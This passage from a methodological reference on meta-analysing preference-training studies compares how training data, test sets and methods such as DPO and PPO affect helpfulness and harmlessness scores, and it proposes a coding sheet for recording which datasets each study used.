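Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) show unusually clearly in *SuperHF* how much the test set matters. Their method repeatedly samples 16 responses to a prompt and trains the model to imitate the one that a reward model scores highest. They compared it with PPO, which they call RLHF, and with Alpaca, a model trained to imitate GPT-3.5's responses. All three started from LLaMA-7B.

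The table shows average scores from a second reward model, which was not used to train the chatbots. Higher scores are better. Each score for a single set covers about 200 prompts, and the last column also includes red-team prompts and general web questions.

| Model | Helpful-base | Harmless-base | Gap | All four prompt sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | −1.73 | −3.49 | 1.76 | −2.73 |
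| Alpaca | 0.07 | −3.79 | 3.86 | −2.23 |
| RLHF | −0.46 | −3.05 | 2.59 | −2.11 |
| SuperHF | 0.45 | −2.58 | 3.03 | −1.58 |

Each model's scores on helpful-base and harmless-base differ by 1.8 to 3.9 points, while RLHF and SuperHF differ by only 0.9 points on helpful-base and 0.5 on harmless-base. Any gap between one paper's helpful-base test score and another's harmless-base test score would therefore mostly reflect differences between the prompts.

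Part of the gap is meaningless because the Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 to every score for just one prompt without changing its loss, so the table doesn't show that SuperHF is worse at being harmless than at being helpful. Comparing two models on the same prompts avoids this problem.

Even then, the ranking can depend on the mix of prompts. Alpaca beats RLHF by 0.53 on helpful-base and loses by 0.74 on harmless-base. Both differences are more than three standard errors, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. If $h$ is the harmless share of a test set made from these two kinds of prompt, RLHF's average lead over Alpaca is

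$$0.74h - 0.53(1-h),$$

which is zero at $h \approx 0.42$. With equal numbers of each kind, RLHF wins by 0.1. In the full HH-RLHF test split, the harmless share is 27%. If the other helpful subsets behave like helpful-base, Alpaca would win there by about 0.2.

Fang and colleagues found a similar reversal with a different reward model. Their scores also show that one method's advantage over another can almost vanish on one subset.

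| Test set | Alpaca | PRO | CLHA | CLHA's lead over PRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless-base | 53.03 | 62.96 | 63.14 | 0.18 |
| Helpful-base | 49.80 | 48.51 | 52.36 | 3.85 |
| Helpful-online | 55.74 | 59.02 | 61.08 | 2.06 |
| Helpful-rejection-sampled | 53.72 | 53.28 | 56.37 | 3.09 |
| All four pooled | 52.72 | 55.35 | 57.72 | 2.37 |

A paper that tested only on harmless-base would have reported a tie between CLHA and PRO, while one that tested only on helpful-base would have reported a clear win for CLHA. The pooled scores match an average weighted by subset size, so they mostly reflect helpfulness.

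The label "pooled" can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues describe their "mixed" test set as containing all four types of data, but it appears to have no harmlessness prompts. It has 5,103 pairs, exactly the combined size of helpful-base and helpful-rejection-sampled, while the full test split has 8,552.

Test sets can also differ because of how each team samples the data. Mukobi and colleagues used only the first question of each conversation. A test on full conversations from harmless-base would often begin after the assistant had already given a harmful answer, which is a different and probably harder situation.

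Overlap with the training data can also inflate test results. A conversation in HH-RLHF yields about four comparisons, and the later ones include the earlier turns. If a team merges the whole dataset and randomly puts 90% of comparisons in the training set, only about one in a thousand test comparisons ($0.1^3$) will have no other comparison from the same conversation in the training set. The test prompt may then contain a response that the model has already learned to prefer or avoid. This could raise every method's score, and methods that memorise more would benefit more. Assigning each conversation entirely to the training set or the test set prevents this overlap.

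The size of this effect is uncertain. The reward model in *SEAL* ranked only 74% of pairs correctly, even though it had been trained on all of them. That is no better than the 67–74% that Bai and colleagues' much larger reward model achieved on unseen comparisons. Light training therefore doesn't seem to cause much memorisation, although many passes through the data might.

Training data can also overlap with an outside benchmark. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) notes that UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, which many papers use for testing. Ivison and colleagues used a version without those prompts for their main results. When they trained on 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone, the truthfulness score fell from 56.6 to 55.7, so shared prompts don't always inflate a result. The risk is greater when a strong model writes the chosen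 responses. In *More is Less*, TruthfulQA scores were higher after training on GPT-4o's responses to UltraFeedback prompts than on self-generated ones. If those prompts included TruthfulQA questions, GPT-4o's responses may have given the trained model answers to test questions.

You can often tell which test set a paper used from the number of test items. For HH-RLHF, 8,552 means the full test split, 2,312 means harmless-base and 2,354 means helpful-base, while a round number such as 300 suggests the team's own sample. If a paper describes a random split but doesn't mention keeping comparisons from the same conversation in the same split, its test set probably overlaps with its training set.

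## Comparing the effect of data with the effect of the training method

Papers that use different training data usually also start from different models, test on different prompts and grade the responses differently, so a meta-analyst can't attribute a difference in their results to any one of these choices. The best evidence comes from single studies that apply several training methods to each of several datasets and hold the rest fixed. The GPT-2 experiment by Chehbouni and colleagues varied the data but always used DPO, so it can't compare methods.

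In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and PPO. They used each method on the helpful-base subset of HH-RLHF and on the full dataset, then scored the responses with a reward model that was not used in training. Llama 2 7B's responses scored 0.532 before preference training.

| Training data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
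| Helpful-base | 0.544 | 0.602 | 0.058 |
| Full HH-RLHF | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.103 |
| Gain from the full dataset | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.045 |

The bottom row shows the effect of the data under each method, and the right-hand column shows the effect of the method on each dataset. The number in the corner is the interaction, meaning PPO gained 0.045 more from the full dataset than DPO did. Without an interaction, PPO's lead would be the same in both rows, and a meta-analyst could adjust for data and method separately. Here, a paper that trained on helpful-base would report a little over half the PPO advantage of a paper that used the full dataset, though both could list their data as HH-RLHF.

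The full dataset is nearly four times as large as helpful-base and adds red-team prompts, so the grid can't separate the effect of size from the effect of content. The column labels also omit training settings that can change the scores. When Xu and colleagues doubled the strength of PPO's drift penalty, its score on the full dataset fell from 0.718 to 0.629. DPO scored 0.597 with the same value of $\beta$, so changing one setting removed most of PPO's lead.

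### Filtering PKU-SafeRLHF

A second grid from the same paper is more directly relevant to safety. Xu and colleagues merged the separate helpfulness and safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF into one preference. They chose the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise.

They then removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and after that, pairs in which both were safe. In every remaining pair, the chosen response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe, so no label favored a response only for being more helpful.

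The table shows how many responses the dataset's official evaluation model classified as safe. Helpfulness is a reward score relative to Beaver, a chatbot that the dataset's makers released.

| Training pairs | DPO, safe | PPO, safe | PPO's lead | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 71.8% | 99.6% | 27.8 | −1.62 | 4.47 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 92.6% | 11.8 | 2.46 | 5.88 |
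| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | 94.9% | −0.9 | −2.86 | −8.04 |

Filtering removed PPO's entire lead in safety. PPO started close to 100%, so its lead in percentage points had to shrink as DPO improved. But this ceiling doesn't explain the whole drop, because the lead also fell from 4.6 to 1.1 and then to −0.2 on the log odds scale, which has no ceiling.

The first filter raised DPO's safety by 9 points and lowered PPO's by 7, so the effect of removing these pairs depends on the training method. A plausible reason is that a reward model can still learn from them that less harm is better, while DPO makes an unsafe response more likely relative to a worse one.

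Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to the preference data, but their results support this only for safety, which varied by 24 points under DPO and by 7 under PPO. Helpfulness was more sensitive under PPO, where the second filter reduced it by 13.9 points, compared with 5.3 under DPO. The PPO model often declined to answer at all, apparently because its reward model had learned only about safety. These refusals can't be detected from its safety rate of 94.9%.

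The paper's main comparison shows a safety rate of 95.8% for DPO trained on the fully filtered data and 99.5% for PPO trained on all pairs. Anyone who copies this comparison will record a gap of 3.7 points between models trained on different data. They will also record PPO as the more helpful method, although DPO was more helpful on the fully filtered data. The results for PPO on filtered data are in an appendix.

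The runs in the table above may not all have started from the same model. All the DPO runs and the PPO run on all pairs started from a model that had been trained to imitate general instruction data and then safe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. The appendix doesn't specify the starting model for the filtered PPO runs, which may have skipped the second step. When PPO was trained on all pairs, skipping that step changed its safety by only 0.1 points but lowered its helpfulness from 4.47 to 1.69. The safety gaps are therefore fairly reliable, but the helpfulness gaps could be off by about 3 points.

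For DPO, the same step raised safety from 55.4% to 71.8%. The examples came from the preference dataset, so this too is an effect of data, although a paper would normally describe it as part of the training procedure.

Xu and colleagues also tried iterated DPO, using a reward model to label the responses. Safety reached 86.7% after one round, 99.7% after two, and 99.9% after three and four. Helpfulness stayed between −3.3 and −2.9, well below PPO's. The loss was the same as in plain DPO, so new responses and labels closed the safety gap without a new algorithm. A meta-analyst could classify this result as an effect of data or of method, and that choice would affect the estimates for both.

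The paper gives a theoretical reason why DPO depends on which responses the dataset covers. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the dataset contains only one comparison, in which the first beats the second. DPO reaches its lowest loss whenever the second response has zero probability, even if the model gives 90% of its probability to the third, which nobody has rated. PPO's penalty rules this out if the reference model never writes the third response. The example is extreme, but it suggests that a gap in the data can harm DPO more than PPO.

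### Five datasets under DPO and PPO

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on five datasets, starting from Tülu 2 each time. They cut each dataset to 60,908 pairs, except the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, because it had only 20,465. The safety score combines XSTest with ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, and was 91.8 before preference training. The overall score averages six categories of ability.

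| Dataset | DPO, safety | PPO, safety | PPO's lead | DPO, overall | PPO, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | 0.6 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 | 12.1 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The paper reports that PPO improves safety by an average of 2.3 points across five datasets, but almost all of this gain comes from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, PPO scores an average of 0.2 points lower, so the overall average is not representative of any of the five.

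The small differences between DPO and PPO may be noise. Training DPO on 158,530 HH-RLHF pairs instead of 60,908 changed the safety score by 0.3 points, and most of the gaps between the two methods are not much larger.

Training on Chatbot Arena data lowered safety under both DPO and PPO. The 2024 version lowered it further, to a score of 58.1 under DPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers prefer more toxic responses, but the volunteers may instead dislike refusals, which would also lower the score on XSTest. It is unclear why safety fell only about half as much under PPO as under DPO.

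The data affected overall quality more than the training method did. Switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised the overall score by 6.3 points under either method, while switching from DPO to PPO added at most 1.2. PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.1 on HH-RLHF.

### Eight algorithms and four datasets

The widest comparison of algorithms and datasets comes from *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with eight algorithms on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets. All eight algorithms learn from a fixed dataset, so PPO is not among them. Most are variants of DPO with a different loss. For example, IPO uses a squared loss, CPO drops the reference model, and ORPO's loss also trains the model to imitate the chosen response.

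In the most successful cleaning procedure, Yeh and Li scored both responses in each pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of the models gave the rejected response the higher score. They used a seventh reward model to score the results. Each cell of the table gives the average score after training on the original data, followed by the average score after training on the cleaned data.

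| Algorithm | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 6.00 → 7.29 | 4.11 → 4.25 | 6.32 → 8.48 | 6.51 → 6.83 |
| CPO | 5.31 → 6.20 | 3.48 → 3.82 | 3.57 → 4.45 | 6.92 → 4.31 |
| SLiC | 5.48 → 6.77 | 3.70 → 3.90 | 5.70 → 6.88 | 6.06 → 6.29 |
| KTO | 4.69 → 5.05 | 3.75 → 3.78 | 3.83 → 3.37 | 6.19 → 6.26 |
| AOT | 4.88 → 6.19 | 3.72 → 3.87 | 6.09 → 7.60 | 5.85 → 6.24 |
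| IPO | 5.57 → 6.50 | 3.42 → 3.72 | 4.81 → 7.21 | 6.58 → 6.76 |
| rDPO | 4.24 → 5.39 | 3.66 → 3.79 | 4.90 → 6.04 | 5.81 → 6.16 |
| ORPO | 4.84 → 5.15 | 4.04 → 6.51 | 5.18 → 5.47 | 6.86 → 7.09 |

The ranking of algorithms mostly changes from one dataset to another. On the original data, CPO ranks fourth on HH-RLHF, seventh on UltraFeedback, last on PKU-SafeRLHF and first on HelpSteer2. IPO ranks second on HH-RLHF and last on UltraFeedback. The rank correlation between datasets, which is 1 when two orders match and close to 0 when they are unrelated, averages only 0.14 over the six pairs. DPO is the exception, ranking first on three datasets and fourth on HelpSteer2.

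Cleaning the data changes the ranking of methods less. The rank correlation between the original and cleaned versions of a dataset averages 0.67. It is lowest on HelpSteer2, where CPO drops from first to last. That drop is suspicious because CPO's reward score fell by 2.6 after cleaning, yet GPT-4o judged the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on the original data in about 70% of comparisons.

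Yeh and Li appear to have tested each model on prompts from its own dataset, so a new dataset changes both the training pairs and the test. Some of the change in rankings may therefore come from the test prompts, and scores on different datasets aren't comparable. The reward model measures overall quality, with no separate score for harmlessness. It may also share biases with the six reward models used to clean the data.

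Even so, the grid shows how a method paper can mislead. Suppose a team cleans PKU-SafeRLHF, trains with IPO, and compares the result with DPO trained on the original pairs. IPO wins by 0.9 points. When both methods are trained on the same data, DPO wins by 1.5 points on the original pairs and by 1.3 on the cleaned ones.

How researchers handle flagged preference pairs can matter more than which algorithm they use. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO scored 6.32 with the original data. It scored 8.48 after Yeh and Li removed the pairs flagged by a vote of reward models, but 3.18 when they kept those pairs and reversed the labels. They argue that some pairs have two bad responses or a vague prompt, which reversing the label can't fix. On HH-RLHF, however, reversing the labels (7.01) worked almost as well as removing the pairs (7.29).

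### Studies that vary only the data or only the method

Other studies vary only the data or only the training method. They can't show whether the two interact, but they give a rough idea of how large each effect is.

Djuhera and colleagues held DPO training fixed and compared five datasets. Their Llama model averaged 50.09 on 14 benchmarks before DPO. Afterwards it averaged between 50.16 with Code-Preference-Pairs and 53.96 with TuluDPO, a large general-purpose mixture. A Qwen model trained on the same datasets averaged between 57.02 and 59.56. TuluDPO also came first on six further models. It has about 270,000 pairs, several times as many as some of the other datasets, so its lead may partly reflect its size.

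The averages differ by up to 3.8 points, but some individual scores differ by more. For Llama, the instruction-following score ranged from 69.9 to 80.4. The scores mainly measure capability, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of data on safety.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, instead kept the data fixed and compared eight algorithms, including DPO, tuning each one over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, all eight had win rates between 87% and 93%, compared with 36% before preference training. The algorithms' results were also hard to tell apart when a model of that size was trained on UltraFeedback.

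The title's claim only partly holds for larger models. With Llama 3.1 8B, four algorithms scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, and the other four scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. The higher-scoring group, which includes DPO, trains on the difference between the scores of the two responses. The lower-scoring group raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one independently. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B.

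Tuning had a larger effect than the choice among tuned algorithms. Adding and tuning $\beta$ raised the summarisation win rate of one algorithm, ASFT, by 43 points. A new method could therefore look far better than an untuned baseline. The study used static pairs and measured no safety outcomes.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, held the data fixed in a larger experiment on maths problems. None of 19 DPO variants did significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, did 11.5 points worse. But the best variant scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, a difference that was significant before the correction for multiple comparisons but not after it. With five runs per variant, the experiment could easily miss a real gain of a few points.

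Li also found that rankings changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. On harder maths problems, methods that had differed by 19 points at the smaller size differed by only about half a point. An advantage measured on one model and test may therefore disappear on a different model or test, even when the training data stay the same.

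Unlike these three studies, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured outcomes close to harmlessness. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on the same set of HH-RLHF comparisons. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting model.

| Outcome | Change from the original model | PPO and DPO |
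| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic text | No clear change | Same verdict |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Worse | Same verdict |
| Recognising immoral actions | Better | Same verdict |
| Truthfulness | Worse | Same verdict |
| Leaking private information | Worse | Same verdict |

On average, the original models failed to recognise 56.8% of immoral actions. PPO reduced this to 38.3% and DPO to 40.3%, so each reduced the rate by at least 16 points, and their results differed by only 2. This agreement is expected because the two methods shared an imitation step, which caused most of the changes in stereotyping and truthfulness. Leaks of private information are a better test of the methods because most of the increase in leaks came after imitation. PPO and DPO still changed the leaks in the same direction.

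The data in this study are also hard to identify. The paper describes about 100,000 comparisons from the "static" subset. The released base and rejection-sampled rounds have 138,793 comparisons, of which 96,256 are for helpfulness, so the paper's count fits a set with no red-team data. But its examples include questions about shoplifting and identity theft, which look like red-team prompts. The share of harmlessness comparisons is therefore best left blank. A different share might have changed the conclusions about both methods.

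### Size, direction and interaction

For each grid, the next table shows how much results varied when only the data changed and how much they varied when only the method changed. The last row uses PKU-SafeRLHF, and its data range covers the original pairs and 13 cleaned versions.

| Grid | Outcome | Range across data | Range across methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe responses, points | 24.0 (DPO), 7.0 (PPO) | 0.9 to 27.8 |
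| Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Reward score | 0.07 (DPO), 0.12 (PPO) | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Safety score | 26.1 (DPO), 13.4 (PPO) | 0.1 to 12.1 |
| Yeh and Li, PKU-SafeRLHF | Reward score | 5.3 (DPO) | 2.8 (original), 5.1 (cleaned) |

Data and training method can both have large effects, and neither effect is always larger. The ranges depend on how widely each team varied each factor. Without Chatbot Arena, the range across datasets in the third row shrinks from 26.1 points to 1.5 under DPO, and the largest gap between methods shrinks from 12.1 points to 0.7.

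The direction of an effect is not stable either. PPO was much safer than DPO on three of the eight training sets and about equal on the other five, but it was less helpful than DPO when trained on fully filtered pairs. General advice such as "use PPO for safety" or "remove ambiguous pairs" fails for at least one combination of data and training method in these grids.

PPO had a large safety lead over DPO only where DPO produced a fairly unsafe model, scoring 81 or less. Where DPO scored above 90, the two methods scored within a point of each other. One explanation is that PPO compensates for poor data and adds little when the data are good. But the lead is PPO's score minus DPO's, so a DPO score that was low by chance would produce the same pattern. The two studies also define safety differently, and only three of the eight cells have a large lead.

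A meta-regression that includes data and method only as separate terms would estimate a single average advantage for PPO, which would be too small for Chatbot Arena and too large for HH-RLHF. Estimating the interaction between data and method requires results for the same methods on several kinds of data, ideally from one study.

None of these grids varies the harmless share while holding the number of comparisons fixed, and none reports over-refusal separately. Ivison and colleagues come closest to reporting it, because they used XSTest, but their safety score combines the XSTest results with toxicity. Most of the evidence on how data and training method interact to affect the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness still has to come from comparisons between papers.

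## Selecting studies and coding their datasets

Comparing results between papers requires a table with one row for each pair of models and columns for their results and training data. Most of the work is deciding which comparisons to include and finding out which data each team used.

### Which comparisons qualify

A comparison of two models belongs in the main table if researchers trained both, measured the helpfulness and harmlessness of each, and gave enough information to identify the preference datasets. The models can differ in training method, data or both, but the table has to record which.

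*DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports comparisons that meet these conditions. The method keeps only 5% of each HH-RLHF subset and adds a loss term that favours words typical of chosen responses. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on a filtered version of HH-RLHF and on a second version that adds ChatGPT responses. A reward model scored each trained model on both kinds of prompt.

| Training data | Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
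| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered HH-RLHF | PRO | 61.30 | 53.07 |
| Filtered HH-RLHF | DPO | 59.51 | 57.05 |
| Filtered HH-RLHF | DEFT-DPO | 65.35 | 60.21 |
| With ChatGPT responses | PRO | 72.95 | 68.49 |
| With ChatGPT responses | DPO | 74.23 | 69.27 |
| With ChatGPT responses | DEFT-DPO | 71.45 | 73.12 |

PRO and DPO used the same data within each version, so a coder can enter the difference between them as an effect of method. DEFT-DPO differs from DPO in both data and loss. It improves both scores on the first version, but on the second it gains 3.9 points of helpfulness and loses 2.8 of harmlessness. The paper's ablation separates the effect of the filter from that of the new loss term, so its rows are more useful to a meta-analyst.

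The same results include ChatGPT and instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models. Comparisons with these models don't qualify, because other developers trained them, mostly on undisclosed data.

Several well-known papers almost qualify for the main table. Sidahmed and colleagues measured harmlessness on one model and helpfulness on another. Afzali and colleagues trained a model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but tested it on a random mix of harmless and helpful prompts and reported one pooled score. Tanwar and Atanasova measured both outcomes, but only on reward models, and they counted reasoning tasks as helpfulness. Such studies can go into secondary tables, one for single outcomes and one for reward models. Their authors may also be able to supply a missing score.

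A paper can qualify even if it doesn't report which subset of a dataset it used or what share of the data concerns harmlessness. Requiring complete information would restrict the table to papers that report their data carefully, and their results may differ from those of other papers.

### Where to search

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a search procedure that would also suit this topic. AI agents carry out a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, and update it as new papers appear. The search started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. It then followed citations forwards and backwards from every included paper, which produced 15,495 records. Screening titles and abstracts left 2,403 papers, and reading the full texts left 420.

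Searching only abstracts would miss relevant papers. Zhu and colleagues and Afzali and colleagues both rely on HH-RLHF, for example, but don't name it in their abstracts. It would be better to start with every paper that cites the original descriptions of HH-RLHF, the red-team transcripts, PKU-SafeRLHF or UltraFeedback. Full-text searches for terms such as "hh-rlhf", "harmless-base" and "XSTest" can find papers with missing or wrong citations. Model pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, are another source. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models trained on HH-RLHF there.

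Many papers that cite the dataset never used it, so a citation doesn't show that a team trained on it. Chehbouni and colleagues chose the 100 citing papers in their survey by Google Scholar's relevance ranking, which depends partly on citations, venue and date. Fewer than half were safety papers. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for preference-training methods or cited the work as background. A search limited to safety papers would therefore miss many training experiments.

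Chehbouni and colleagues searched 100 papers for keywords such as "trade-off", "balance" and "tax", and half of the papers mentioned the tradeoff as a drawback of safety. Because this view is common, coders should enter only measured outcomes and ignore how a paper describes the tradeoff. The 100 papers are a good starting set for a citation search but a poor sample for a meta-analysis because, as the researchers acknowledge, the ranking used to select them may leave out older or less cited work.

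Citations can also point to the wrong dataset. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) cites Ganguli and colleagues, who published the red-team transcripts, but gives a dataset size of 161,000, which matches the preference data. A coder can tell whether a paper belongs in the table only by reading its data section.

PRISMA 2020, by Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), is the standard guideline for reporting a literature search. Reviewers who follow it publish the full search string for every database, the date of each search, and the number of records they found, removed and kept at each stage. They also list the papers that seemed to qualify but that they excluded, and explain why. That list matters here because such papers are common and another reviewer might reasonably include some of them.

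### Preprints and repeated versions

*AutoAnalysis* excludes preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Applying that rule here would leave out the most recent evidence, because many papers on preference training first appear as preprints.

Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, provide some evidence on how preprints affect a synthesis. They collected results for four commercial language models from 1,737 papers and estimated how much step-by-step reasoning improves a model's score. The average gain in maths was 14.6 points across all papers and 13.5 across the peer-reviewed ones. In symbolic reasoning, it was 8.9 and 9.1. Two gains of about 2 points were statistically significant only in the full set. The large gains barely changed, but this might not hold for papers whose authors test their own training methods. The safest choice is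 to include preprints, record their status and check whether the results depend on them.

Each experiment should enter the table only once, even if its paper has several versions. Vaccaro and colleagues removed duplicates by matching titles and DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications). A preprint and its conference version often have different DOIs and sometimes different titles, so coders should also compare authors and results. They should take the scores from the latest version, but keep the earlier one if its appendix describes the data in more detail.

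Separate papers can also be related. Fang and Zhu led the work on both *DEFT* and the earlier method CLHA, and both papers use HH-RLHF with added ChatGPT responses. Both papers belong in the table, with a shared group label so that the analysis doesn't treat them as fully independent. Baseline scores that a paper copies from an earlier one should count only once.

### The coding sheet

The coding sheet below is this reference's proposal, not an established standard. Coders fill in one sheet per trained model rather than one per paper, because a paper's baseline and new method may have used different data.

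| Field | Allowed values | Why it matters | If unreported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset and version | Name, with release or download date | Contents change between releases | Enter the name; version "not reported" |
| Subsets | Any combination of released subsets | They determine which behaviour the labels reward | Infer only from a distinctive count or description |
| Number of comparisons | Count after filters and splits | Size affects results and helps identify subsets | "Not reported", never the size of the full release |
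| Harmless share | 0–100%; not applicable if each pair has two labels | It strongly affects refusal | Calculate from subset counts, or "not reported" |
| Who wrote the prompts | Crowdworkers, red-teamers, chatbot users, a model, mixed | A model learns to refuse particular kinds of request | Use dataset documentation if the subset is known |
| Source of responses | Named models, the model in training, people, mixed | Style can become a cue for the label | Use documentation only if the team kept the original responses |
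| Direction in which red-teamers chose | More harmful, less harmful, not applicable | It affects how conversations continue | Use dataset documentation |
| Who labelled | Crowdworkers, named model, fixed rule, mixed | Labellers often disagree | "Not reported", unless the code loads the released labels |
| Rule for conflicts between objectives | Separate labels, safety first, helpfulness first, combined score, not applicable | The same pair can teach opposite preferences | "Not reported" |
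| Filters | Type and number removed; none | Filters can change the harmless share | "Not reported"; "none" requires a statement or code |
| Pairs with two unsafe responses | Kept, removed, none present | Removing them affects DPO and PPO differently | "Not reported" |
| Pairs that penalise over-refusal | Number of pairs in which an answer beats a refusal of a safe request; none | Such examples can reduce over-refusal at little cost to safety | "Not reported" |
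| Prompts used in reinforcement learning | Source and number; not applicable | They can differ from the reward model's prompts | "Not reported", never copied from the reward model's data |
| Test subset | Subset, number of prompts, first turn or full conversation | Changing it can reverse a ranking | Infer from a distinctive count or pooled scores |
| Overlap between training and test data | None, possible, known | It can inflate scores | "Possible" for a random split of comparisons, otherwise "not reported" |

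Coders should also note whether each value came from the paper, the dataset's documentation, the code, the authors or an inference. Documentation can establish how the dataset's makers collected it, but not which filters, splits or labels a later team used.

Coders should record "not reported" as a separate value from "none" and "not applicable", and should never replace it with the default. Park and colleagues found no subset for 16% of their 18,127 records and no number of prompt examples for 50%. They suggest that missing prompt settings probably mean the default setup. That may be true for prompts, but making the same assumption about HH-RLHF could distort estimates of how the choice of preference data affects reported tradeoffs.

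Suppose four papers name their preference data only as HH-RLHF. The harmless subset actually makes up 0%, 26%, 26% and 49% of their data, and their models refuse 1%, 24%, 26% and 40% of safe prompts. If a coder enters 26% for all four, refusal rates will differ by up to 39 points among studies that appear to use identical data. An analyst would then attribute that variation to the methods or leave it unexplained, and so underestimate the effect of the data.

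Conflicting information needs the same caution. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) names the helpful subset as its training data but gives a size of 169,000, which matches the training and test splits of all four subsets combined. The share of harmlessness data is 0% if the name is right and about 26% if the count is right. The count may describe the public dataset rather than the data used for training, so the best entry is "not reported", with both possible shares in a note. *Leftover Lunch* reports its data clearly in little space, listing all four subsets by name and identifying the earlier paper whose data splits it reused.

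### Fields that are easy to miscode

The number of comparisons in a dataset may differ greatly from the number used in training. Oh and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs from each part of HH-RLHF and trained on the parts separately, so the public totals don't apply. For UltraFeedback, they paired the best response with the second best.

A dataset may also supply only the prompts. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, use about 160,000 HH-RLHF samples. The model being trained writes two new responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model for each objective picks the better one. A share of 26% would describe at most the prompts. Coders should record the model being trained as the source of the responses and the reward models as the labellers.

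Coders can sometimes work out an unreported test mix from the scores. If a paper gives harmlessness, helpfulness and pooled scores, and the pooled score averages over all prompts, the harmless share of the test set is

$$h = \frac{\text{pooled} - \text{helpfulness}}{\text{harmlessness} - \text{helpfulness}}$$

For DPO on the first version of the data in *DEFT*, the pooled score is 57.72, so $h = (57.72 - 57.05)/(59.51 - 57.05) = 0.27$. The full HH-RLHF test split has the same share. The method fails when the two scores are nearly equal, because rounding has a large effect on $h$.

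The number of test prompts matters even when the subset is clear. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) compares four versions of a small model on 50 prompts from harmless-base and 50 from helpful-base. With 50 prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

How to code overlap between training and validation data can depend on a single word in a paper. The contrastive-rewards paper describes 8,550 randomly selected validation samples, almost exactly the size of the official test split (8,552). If the team used the official split, "randomly" is misleading. If it drew its own sample, comparisons from the same conversation probably ended up in both training and validation. The team's code would show which split it used, and until that is checked, overlap should be recorded as "possible".

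### Two papers coded line by line

The experiments by Sidahmed and colleagues and by Afzali and colleagues don't qualify for the main table, but they are useful for practice. Sidahmed and colleagues describe their preference data clearly, while Afzali and colleagues give conflicting details. The left column below covers only the harmlessness experiment, and the right column covers the larger model trained on both kinds of comparison.

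| Field | Sidahmed and colleagues | Afzali and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset and version | HH-RLHF, version not reported | HH-RLHF, version not reported |
| Subsets | Harmless-base, inferred from the count and source model | Harmless-base and probably helpful-base, inferred from counts |
| Number of comparisons | 42,000, before any held-out split | About 49,500 |
| Harmless share | 100% | 51% from the appendix; the main text suggests 26% |
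| Who wrote the prompts | Red-teamers | Red-teamers and other crowdworkers |
| Source of responses | 52-billion-parameter model | The same model, if both subsets are base data |
| Direction in which red-teamers chose | More harmful, from documentation; the paper has the opposite | More harmful, from documentation |
| Who labelled | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers for the baseline, a small model for the new method |
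| Rule for conflicts between objectives | Not applicable | Separate labels, one objective per pair |
| Filters | Not reported | Over 512 tokens removed, from the appendix; the main text has the opposite |
| Pairs with two unsafe responses | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pairs that penalise over-refusal | Not reported | Not reported |
| Prompts used in reinforcement learning | Same dataset, number not reported | Not applicable |
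| Test subset | Apparently harmless-base, size not reported | Random mix from both test splits |
| Overlap between training and test data | Not reported | Not reported |

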